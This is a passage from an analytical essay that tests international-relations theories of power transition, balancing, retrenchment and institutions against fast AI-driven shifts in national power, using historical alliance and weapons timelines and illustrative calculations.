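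Powell's condition helps to explain why the threat of sabotage might work and why it is dangerous. Sabotage destroys much less than war. If it destroyed only 5 per cent of what was at stake, and worked as decisively as war does in the model, a shift of just over five percentage points would be enough to justify it. The threat is therefore far more believable than a threat of nuclear war. But a state would be tempted to carry it out over small shifts or false alarms, and sabotage could itself start the war it was meant to prevent. A fast bid for a decisive lead would also leave the rival little time to prepare its sabotage.

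Mueller raises another problem with the proposal, drawing on a critique he wrote at RAND with Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr. A state that is losing the race might accept the loss of its own AI projects if it could destroy the leader's more advanced ones. Threatening to sabotage it in return would not deter such a state. The leader would have to threaten something worse, which its rival might not believe, and a state that expected its sabotage to remain anonymous might not fear any threat.

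*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in the newsletter of RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, calls the proposal compelling but argues against having great powers enforce limits on AI by threatening to attack one another. It proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

MAIM works only if each side can sabotage the other's AI projects, so making those projects more resilient undermines it. Mueller cites *Superintelligence Strategy* for the idea of reassuring China by deliberately leaving American AI infrastructure open to attack. This would be difficult, because private companies own most of that infrastructure and much of it is duplicated. Clark reports that the later version of Burdette and Demelash's paper instead recommends many dispersed and hardened data centres, so that an attack on a few sites could not stop the work.

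In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also put resilience first. They want the United States to prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, including a rival's rapidly improving weapons, and do not offer a way to win the race or slow it down.

Hardened data centres make an attack less tempting because it would achieve less, but they don't solve the commitment problem. Avaria would still expect to receive 44 units instead of 56, and would still have no reason to trust Belmark's promises. It would have no good way to act on its fears, so it might resort to something worse than attacking the data centres.

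### Can a rising state promise restraint?

The most direct remedy for a commitment problem is a promise that others can believe. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use advanced AI to threaten their survival, even if it had the power to. They think giving this assurance is in America's own interest, because a preventive war would be very damaging even if America won.

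Words alone can't show that a state is peaceful, because an aggressive state would say the same things. Patell and Guest therefore consider costly signals, using a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Type of signal | How a state could use it to show restraint | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Promise in public, so that breaking the promise would ruin its reputation | A dominant state may no longer need a good reputation, and its voters may not mind |
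| Sunk costs | Give up something valuable now | An aggressive state would pay too, to avoid an attack before it is ready |
| Instalment costs | Take on expenses that continue whatever it does later | The same |
| Reducible costs | Hand over assets that it gets back only if it keeps its word | The assets would have to be worth more to it than domination |

The last type is the most promising in principle because it rewards restraint. But AI may create so much wealth that a sum that looks enormous today would look trivial by the time the promise was tested. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the people in charge may be replaced, or may themselves change once domination is within reach. Even a sincere promise is therefore weak evidence of how a later president would act.

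Any promise would also have to cover American companies, because Chinese military researchers have treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program beat the best human Go players, as an extension of American state power.

#### Making domination impossible

A stronger approach is to make American AI systems unable to help violate another country's sovereignty, or make them reliably refuse to. An adversary would then not need to trust anyone's intentions. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. As a modest first step, AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. This would commit the United States to nothing new, because it has already promised to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter.

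A full guarantee would be much harder. Developers cannot yet reliably make a model refuse certain requests, and anyone with a copy of the model can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. China would need to know that America had no secret data centre running a less restricted system. Harmless research could still lead to weapons, and each generation of AI would have to pass the restriction on to the next. A technique for making an AI's principles permanent would itself be dangerous, because someone could use it to make bad principles permanent.

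#### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest concede that none of this would fully reassure a government that was certain both that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it was hostile. But no government is likely to be certain of both. An adversary may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, or that it would use it to destroy anybody.

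Suppose, to use invented figures, that Chinese leaders put the chance of the first at 30 per cent, the chance of the second, given the first, at 50 per cent, and the chance of the third, given both, at 40 per cent. The combined chance that the United States would trample China would then be 6 per cent. A package of imperfect measures that halved the third figure would cut the total to 3 per cent. That may be low enough to make waiting look better than a nuclear war, although it would not satisfy anyone who needed certainty.

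An adversary may also expect the American lead to be temporary. The United States would then have to promise restraint only until others caught up, which might take 20 months, the median lag in Bostrom's Cold War cases. That promise would be easier to believe than a permanent one. But if the United States had a decisive advantage and expected to lose it within two years, it would itself be the declining power in Powell's model, with the most to gain from fighting before it lost that advantage.

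## Theories that give states time to respond

In the theories where rapid shifts in power cause war, a declining state can do little except bargain or fight. In most other theories of great-power politics, it can also rearm, look for allies, give up distant commitments or revise international rules. All of these take time, and states used to have plenty of it. Lynch and Hoffman (2020), in *Past Eras of Great Power Competition*, write that great-power transitions over the past five centuries have taken "decades, not years".

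### Balancing

Balancing means countering a stronger state by building up one's own forces or by forming alliances. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states do this because no world government will protect them. A balance can form even if no state wants one, because states looking after their own safety tend to stop any one state from dominating.

Waltz conceded in 2000 that his theory could predict that a new balance of power would form, but not when. A fast shift in power therefore couldn't refute the theory, but it could make the prediction useless to anyone who needed the balance before the shift was over.

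Organski and Kugler (1981) explain in *The War Ledger* why the traditional version of the theory relies so heavily on alliances. It assumes that no state can increase its own strength very much, so a threatened state has to add the strength of others. Alliances would work less well if AI allowed one state to keep multiplying its strength, because an alliance adds strength only once. An equally strong partner doubles a state's strength, but a faster-growing rival eventually cancels out that gain.

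| Rival's growth (the allies grow by 3%) | Time gained by doubling one's strength |
|---|---|
| 5% a year | 36 years |
| 30% a year | 3 years |
| 100% a year | 1 year |

Alliances can take years to negotiate. In June 1890 Germany let its secret treaty with Russia lapse, which gave Russia a strong reason to turn to France. In August 1891 France and Russia agreed to consult each other. Their generals drafted a military convention a year later, and the alliance took effect in January 1894. France had needed such an ally since German unification in 1871, but Bismarck had spent most of the next two decades keeping it isolated.

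NATO formed more quickly. The United States, Britain and Canada began secret talks in March 1948, and twelve countries signed the treaty in April 1949. The alliance had no working joint command until 1951, after the Korean War had alarmed its members.

In the Anglo-German naval race, Britain took longer to recognise the German threat than to build the first battleship of a new type. Germany passed its first Navy Law in 1898, but the minister in charge of the Royal Navy did not tell his colleagues until October 1902 that the German fleet was designed for a possible war with Britain. Britain later took 14 months to build HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made older ones obsolete. Germany's first equivalent entered service in October 1909, almost three years after *Dreadnought*.

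Modern weapons take much longer. The Pentagon chose a company to develop the F-35 fighter in October 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in July 2015. The next table shows how far power could shift during each of these responses if a leading country started with 25 per cent of world output and the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent a year.

| Response | Time taken | Leader's share afterwards, growing by 5% | By 30% | By 100% |
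|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO treaty | 1 year | 25% | 30% | 39% |
| Germany's answer to *Dreadnought* | 2.8 years | 26% | 39% | 68% |
| Franco-Russian alliance | 3.5 years | 26% | 43% | 77% |
| F-35 | 13.8 years | 30% | 89% | Over 99% |

With 5 per cent growth, states could field even a new fighter before the balance changed much. With 30 per cent growth, they could still form an alliance in time, but could not field the fighter. If output doubled every year, only the NATO treaty would be ready before the leader had more than half of world output. These figures also assume that the other states start to respond on the first day.

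#### Balancing too little

States often respond late to threats. In *Unanswered Threats* (2006), the political scientist Randall Schweller calls this underbalancing and blames domestic politics. A government may not respond if its leaders disagree about how serious the threat is, if the country is deeply divided, or if the government might lose power by rearming. His examples include Britain and France in the 1930s. France had more than ten governments between Hitler's appointment as chancellor and the Munich agreement of 1938.

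In *Power transition in process*, Duan adds reasons why even a dominant state may fail to stop a challenger. It is hard to predict which country will become a challenger, and a rising power may accommodate the dominant state to avoid early hostility. Long dominance can also lead a government to misjudge how well it is managing other states' incentives.

So the durations in the table are closer to a minimum than an average. Britain took four years after 1898 to agree that it had a problem. A country that took as long would have almost no time left to respond if a rival's economy were growing by 30 per cent a year.

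A threat of force can sometimes prevent a power shift before it starts. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises a theory he developed with Alexandre Debs. They argue that economic growth rarely causes large, rapid shifts, and that most come from military investment. In their theory, a state won't make an investment that its rivals can see perfectly, because it knows they would attack before the weapons were ready. The threat works only if the programme takes longer to finish than rivals take to notice it and prepare an attack. A secret AI project that produced a cyberweapon in a few weeks would be neither visible enough nor slow enough for the threat to work.

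### Power transition

A. F. K. Organski introduced power transition theory in 1958 to challenge the idea that a balance of power brings peace. He thought war was most likely when two leading states were about equal in power and least likely when one was far ahead. In this theory, the dominant state arranges the international order to suit itself and its allies. When other countries become powerful later, the benefits have already been shared out. A dissatisfied country may fight for a bigger share, but only when it is strong enough to have a chance of winning.

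The danger of war therefore builds up slowly. *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo* (Kim, 1992) reports that Organski and Kugler thought a large enough change in power took a long time, and that they examined about twenty years before each war.

Later researchers often treat two states as equals when the challenger has between 80 and 120 per cent of the leader's power. Crossing this zone takes ln(120/80), or about 0.405, divided by the difference between the two states' continuous growth rates.

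| Challenger's growth (the leader grows by 3%) | Time in the danger zone |
|---|---|
| 5% a year | 21 years |
| 10% a year | 6.2 years |
| 30% a year | 21 months |
| 100% a year | 7 months |

If the risk of war in the zone stayed at, say, 2 per cent a year, a 21-year crossing would carry a total risk of about 35 per cent and a seven-month crossing 1.2 per cent. The faster crossing would therefore be safer unless war were at least about 35 times as likely at any given moment during it.

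Organski thought a rapid rise was more dangerous than a slow one, because neither country would have time to adjust. But he expected "great and sudden shifts in national power" to become less likely once every country had industrialised, and thought scholars would then need a new theory. Advanced AI could bring sudden shifts back without restoring the other conditions his theory relied on.

#### What the tests found

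In his master's thesis, *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, Fogg (2009) tested directly whether the speed of a power transition affects the likelihood of war. He used CINC scores for nearly all pairs of states between 1821 and 2001, more than 571,000 observations, and found that faster transitions made war more likely. He had recognised that slower transitions could instead make war more likely, because they keep two states near equality for longer.

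His finding is weaker evidence about AI than the size of the dataset suggests. Mobilisation raises a country's CINC score, so in some cases the approaching war may have caused the power shift. The period also contains no economic shifts as fast as those in the AI scenarios.

Kim's own test covered 1648 to 1815 and counted allies' support as part of each side's power. When the weaker side rose from 15 per cent of the stronger side's power to equality, the estimated probability of war rose from 62 to 96 per cent. This calculation effectively sets everything else in the model to zero, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Kim also compared pairs of countries over whole periods, such as 1800 to 1815, so the test cannot show whether seven months of equality would be as dangerous as fifteen years.

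Also in 1992, Kim and Morrow modelled the decisions of both the rising and the declining state and tested the model statistically. They concluded that overtaking has no special importance. A foreseeable rise to 70 per cent of the other state's power should affect a country's demands in the same way as a rise to 100 or 130 per cent. Their statistical results also showed that measures of a country's power have to include support from its allies. Declining states tend to recruit allies, so the rising state may overtake them in its own resources before it overtakes them in power with allies included.

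Kim and Morrow's main objection to power transition theory is that grievances should not be able to pile up until they cause a major war. As a country rises, others anticipate its rise and grant its demands one at a time. No government starts a war that it expects to be long and bloody, so wars become more likely when governments expect few losses. Big wars begin as small ones and grow when other powers join in.

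This objection is persuasive for a rise that takes decades, but it depends on slow change as much as the theory does. If a challenger crosses the whole danger zone in seven months, there may be no time for even one round of concessions, and its grievances could pile up after all.

DiCicco and Levy reviewed this research in 1999 and found that it had mostly made progress but was still weak on when the wars start, who starts them and what drives them, which are the questions that matter most for a fast shift.

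A related theory, power cycle theory, focuses on sudden changes in a country's prospects. P2P Foundation's *A. F. K. Organski's Power Transition Theory* reproduces a summary of it by the political scientist Joshua Goldstein. Charles Doran and Wes Parsons fitted curves to the relative power of nine great powers between 1815 and 1975, then examined 77 cases in which one of them started a war. The wars were more likely to become extensive if they began near a turning point or a sudden change in the pace of a country's rise or decline. Doran and Parsons think governments are most likely to misjudge or overreact at these points. Goldstein is somewhat sceptical of their method, but an AI boom would be the kind of break in trend they had in mind.

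#### If the leader pulls away

The theory's prediction is surprisingly peaceful if the country that benefits from AI is already the strongest. On Beckley's figures, China's output in 2024 was 64 per cent of America's, which is below the danger zone. If the American economy grew by 30 per cent a year and China's by 3 per cent, China's output would fall in under four years to 27 per cent of America's, the median level Lind found for great powers.

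Organski's theory predicts that a shift in power toward the United States would make war less likely, because China could no longer hope to win. Waltz's balancing theory predicts that other states would ally against the United States. If the shift were fast enough, they might not finish forming a coalition before the United States was too strong to challenge, and the outcome would be closer to Organski's prediction than to Waltz's.

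#### Causes that don't depend on speed

Equal power only gives a challenger the opportunity to fight. Rauch argues in *Beyond Peace and War* that a transition can be peaceful if the rising state is satisfied with the international order, and that the rising state may not want to lead. The United States, for example, had the resources to overtake Britain long before it tried to lead. Rauch also rejects the usual assumption that the dominant state is satisfied with the order, because the United States has often broken rules it helped to write.

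A country's satisfaction doesn't depend on how fast it grows. If China overtook the United States in seven months, Chinese leaders would probably still have the grievances they had at the start. Rauch advises other states to avoid policies that create dissatisfaction, but they would have to do this before the shift began.

*When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, which examines twelve power shifts among the great powers between 1860 and 1945, gives another explanation that doesn't depend on speed. It argues that war is likely if the declining state's army plans to win by manoeuvre, and that the shift will pass peacefully if the army plans to wear the enemy down. A declining state presumably finds war more tempting when its generals promise a quick victory. AI weapons might make such promises more common, but that would result from what the weapons can do, not from how fast power shifts.

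A slow shift in power gives states more chances to respond, but they may use those chances badly. Having plenty of time has not kept most transitions peaceful. Lynch and Hoffman cite Graham Allison's study, in which 12 of 16 confrontations between a rising power and an established one ended in war.

### Long cycles

George Modelski's theory of long cycles, which Mandle's comparison of Germany and China drew on, has the longest timescale. Each century-long cycle has four phases. A global war decides who will lead, and the winner establishes an order that other countries want. As those countries feel safer, they need the leader less and resent it more. Finally, the leader's power spreads to rivals until another global war begins.

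Modelski dated the last two cycles as follows.

| Phase | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Global war | 1792–1815 | 1914–45 |
| World power | 1815–49 | 1945–73 |
| Delegitimation (the leader loses support) | 1849–80 | 1973–2000 |
| Deconcentration (its power spreads to rivals) | 1880–1914 | 2000–30 |

The average phase lasts about 30 years, so the 4.7-year shift in the scenario with 30 per cent growth could begin and end within one phase. In the theory, power spreads gradually during deconcentration and a new leader emerges only from the next global war, so it would make no prediction about a shift this fast.

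The phases can also overlap. Mandle dates Britain's delegitimation from the Crimean War, which broke out in 1853, to the end of the Boer War in 1902, but he starts deconcentration in 1885, 17 years before delegitimation ends. With overlaps that long, the theory is too imprecise to place a five-year shift in a particular phase.

Modelski later renamed the global-war phase "macrodecision", a term that allows for choosing a leader without a war. An AI race could perhaps be one way to do this. That would preserve the idea of a cycle but not its timing, and the timing distinguishes the theory from the simpler claim that leading powers eventually decline.

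Mandle defends the cycles as a way to organise historical comparisons, and doesn't claim that they predict the future. This use is reasonable, since Modelski found only five cycles in five hundred years.

### Retrenchment

A declining state can also retrench, which means reducing its commitments to match its resources. It might cut its armed forces, rely more on allies or settle disputes it no longer has the resources to pursue. In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent studied 18 cases of great-power decline since 1870. A case began when a great power fell in the great powers' GDP ranking and stayed at the lower rank for at least five years. They measured the speed of its decline by the change in its share of the great powers' total GDP over those years.

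The declining state retrenched in 11 to 15 of these cases. Six of the 15 later recovered their rank, while none of the three that refused to retrench did. This comparison is weak evidence because only three states refused. If every declining state had a 40 per cent chance of recovery whether or not it retrenched, all three would still fail to recover about one time in five.

MacDonald and Parent also found that the rate of decline best explained how much a state retrenched, with faster decline bringing deeper cuts. This suggests that speed helps states respond, because a sharp fall is harder to ignore. But their method needs five years to identify a decline. In the scenario with 30 per cent growth, the leader would have half of world output before any of its rivals qualified as a case of decline.

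Britain took more than a decade to retrench before the First World War. After American pressure in 1895, it accepted arbitration of the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, and in 1898 it avoided war with France over Fashoda, an outpost on the Nile. It then allied with Japan in 1902 and settled colonial disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. Mandle treats Venezuela and Fashoda as signs that Britain was losing its authority, but settling those disputes also freed it to concentrate on Germany.

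Even a willing government needs time to withdraw its troops. Moscow agreed in 1990 to remove its forces from eastern Germany, but the last of them didn't leave until August 1994, even though nobody was attacking them and Germany was paying for much of their new housing.

Retrenchment might also save too little to matter. Suppose a country spends 3 per cent of its output on defence and has capital worth three years of output. If it abolished its armed forces and invested all the savings, its capital would grow only one percentage point a year faster. That could help against a rival growing two points faster, but would hardly matter against one growing 27 points faster.

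### Institutions and peaceful change

John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that a country that has just won a major war can make its lead last by accepting limits on its own power. Weaker states then have less reason to fear it and more reason to follow its rules. In a 2008 article, he described the Western order as hard to overturn and easy to join, so China might rise within it. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) notes that Ikenberry does not think American decline must bring the order down.

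Institutions have an advantage over alliances and weapons because they already exist when a shift begins and can restrain states at once. Lynch and Hoffman note that, in institutionalist theories, institutions can long outlast the power of the states that created them. But changing them to reflect a new distribution of power is slow. In December 2010 the member governments of the International Monetary Fund approved a reform that gave more votes to China and other emerging economies. It did not take effect until January 2016, largely because the US Congress delayed it. In that time, a leading country whose economy grew by 30 per cent a year could have come to produce more than half of world output.

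A fast shift could also weaken the reasons for accepting limits. In Ikenberry's account, a leading state restrains itself partly because it expects to need a friendly international order after its advantage fades. It would have less reason to restrain itself if it expected AI to make that advantage permanent. A state that expected to lose its lead in two years might have more reason, but it would have to get other states to agree to the rules within that time.

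#### Three kinds of change

He and colleagues, including the political scientist T. V. Paul, separate three kinds of change in the international order. Systemic change redistributes power among great powers. Institutional change alters the rules and organisations through which they deal with one another. A systems transition, the deepest kind, alters the basic units of world politics, for example by making technology companies as important as states. AI might drive all three, but much of the debate about AI covers only the first.

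They think competition between the United States and China is likely to resemble a tug-of-war without a clear winner. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and current military technology favours defence. Many smaller states refuse to join either side, so neither country can easily build a large coalition. This makes it harder for a rising rival to gather allies against the country it is overtaking, but also harder for that country to find allies of its own.

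He and colleagues describe three peaceful outcomes. In peaceful coexistence, which they consider the most realistic, states respect one another's territory and tolerate their differences. In adaptable concerts, changing groups of great and regional powers manage particular problems together. In inclusive governance, the least likely, companies, experts and campaign groups share authority with governments. A fast shift would disrupt peaceful coexistence least, because it needs little or no reform of existing institutions. The other two require long negotiations, and inclusive governance also requires powerful states to give up some authority.

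Part of their timetable assumes ordinary economic growth. They expect that two-power rivalry need not last more than two decades, because India, Brazil and Indonesia should be much closer to the two powers economically by 2050. An AI boom confined to one country would upset that forecast long before then. They also accept that a single power could change everything if it monopolised a foolproof offensive weapon, but they consider this unlikely in the near term because advanced technology spreads quickly. Their optimism therefore depends partly on technology spreading, which might happen too slowly to prevent a fast shift.

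The best historical evidence for these theories is the end of the Cold War. The balance of power changed within about three years, faster than in any peaceful rise on record, and the two superpowers did not fight. But the shift happened because the weaker side collapsed, and Moscow still had its nuclear weapons. The case shows that a rapid shift can be peaceful when the losing government decides not to resist, but it does not show that a government would accept being overtaken just as quickly by a thriving rival.

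### If AI speeds up the response too

These comparisons all compare projected shifts with historical response times, but a state falling behind would probably have AI too. If AI made both shifts and responses ten times faster, the theories might apply much as before. Avaria's three-year treaty negotiation would take less than four months, and the warship it took eight years to build would take less than ten months.

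States have sometimes responded to threats quickly. Britain and the Soviet Union had distrusted each other for over twenty years, but they signed an agreement to fight together on 12 July 1941, 20 days after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. A sudden and obvious threat can overcome the hesitation that Schweller describes. When roadside bombs were killing American soldiers in Iraq, the Pentagon made mine-resistant vehicles its top priority in May 2007 and had thousands of them there about a year later. AI could shorten such efforts by designing equipment, planning production and analysing intelligence.

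AI would help less with responses that need other governments' consent. Finland and Sweden applied together to join NATO in May 2022. Both had modern armed forces that had worked with NATO for years, yet Finland waited 11 months and Sweden 22, mainly because Turkey and Hungary held up their applications. Better drafting or faster analysis would not have removed those delays, because Turkey wanted concessions and could get them by waiting.

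A more basic problem is that a state losing relative power because of AI will usually have worse AI than its rival, or fewer chips to run it on. If its AI were as good and as plentiful as its rival's, power would not be shifting much. AI is therefore likely to speed up states' responses most when power is shifting little and they have the least need to respond.

That would not always be fatal, because a defender may not have to match its rival. Dispersing missile launchers or patching software might be enough to protect a weaker state, and second-best AI could make both much faster. A state also needs no time to create the arsenals and alliances it already has. The counter-argument is strongest for defensive measures that one government can carry out alone with existing equipment, and weakest for new coalitions and institutional reform.

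### Which predictions depend on speed

The times in the table are historical, so faster responses would allow the predictions in the first group to survive somewhat faster shifts.

| Prediction | How speed affects it |
|---|---|
| **Needs slow change** | |
| Threatened states restore the balance (Waltz) | Alliances took one to three and a half years, and a modern fighter about 14 |
| Others grant a rising state's demands before grievances pile up (Kim and Morrow) | Each concession takes time to negotiate |
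| Leadership passes through four phases (Modelski) | Each phase lasts about 30 years |
| Declining states retrench, and some recover (MacDonald and Parent) | It takes five years just to identify a case |
| Institutions adjust to new powers (Ikenberry) | One modest reform took five years |
| Rivals deter a visible arms build-up by threatening to attack (Monteiro) | They must notice it and be ready to strike before it is finished |
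| **Grows stronger with speed** | |
| A state attacks because its rival cannot promise future restraint (Powell) | More power shifts in each round of bargaining |
| Faster transitions make war more likely (Fogg) | Governments have less time to adjust, though the danger zone is also shorter |
| Governments overreact to a sudden break in trend (Doran and Parsons) | A faster shift makes a sharper break |
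| **Does not depend on speed** | |
| Nuclear weapons deter conquest (Fearon) | Holds at any speed while enough weapons can survive an attack |
| Dissatisfied rising states are more dangerous than satisfied ones (Rauch) | Satisfaction depends on the order and a state's place in it |
| Plans for a war of manoeuvre make war likelier (*When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*) | Depends on the declining state's military strategy |
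| War is less likely when states expect it to be costly (Kim and Morrow) | Depends on what leaders expect a war to cost |
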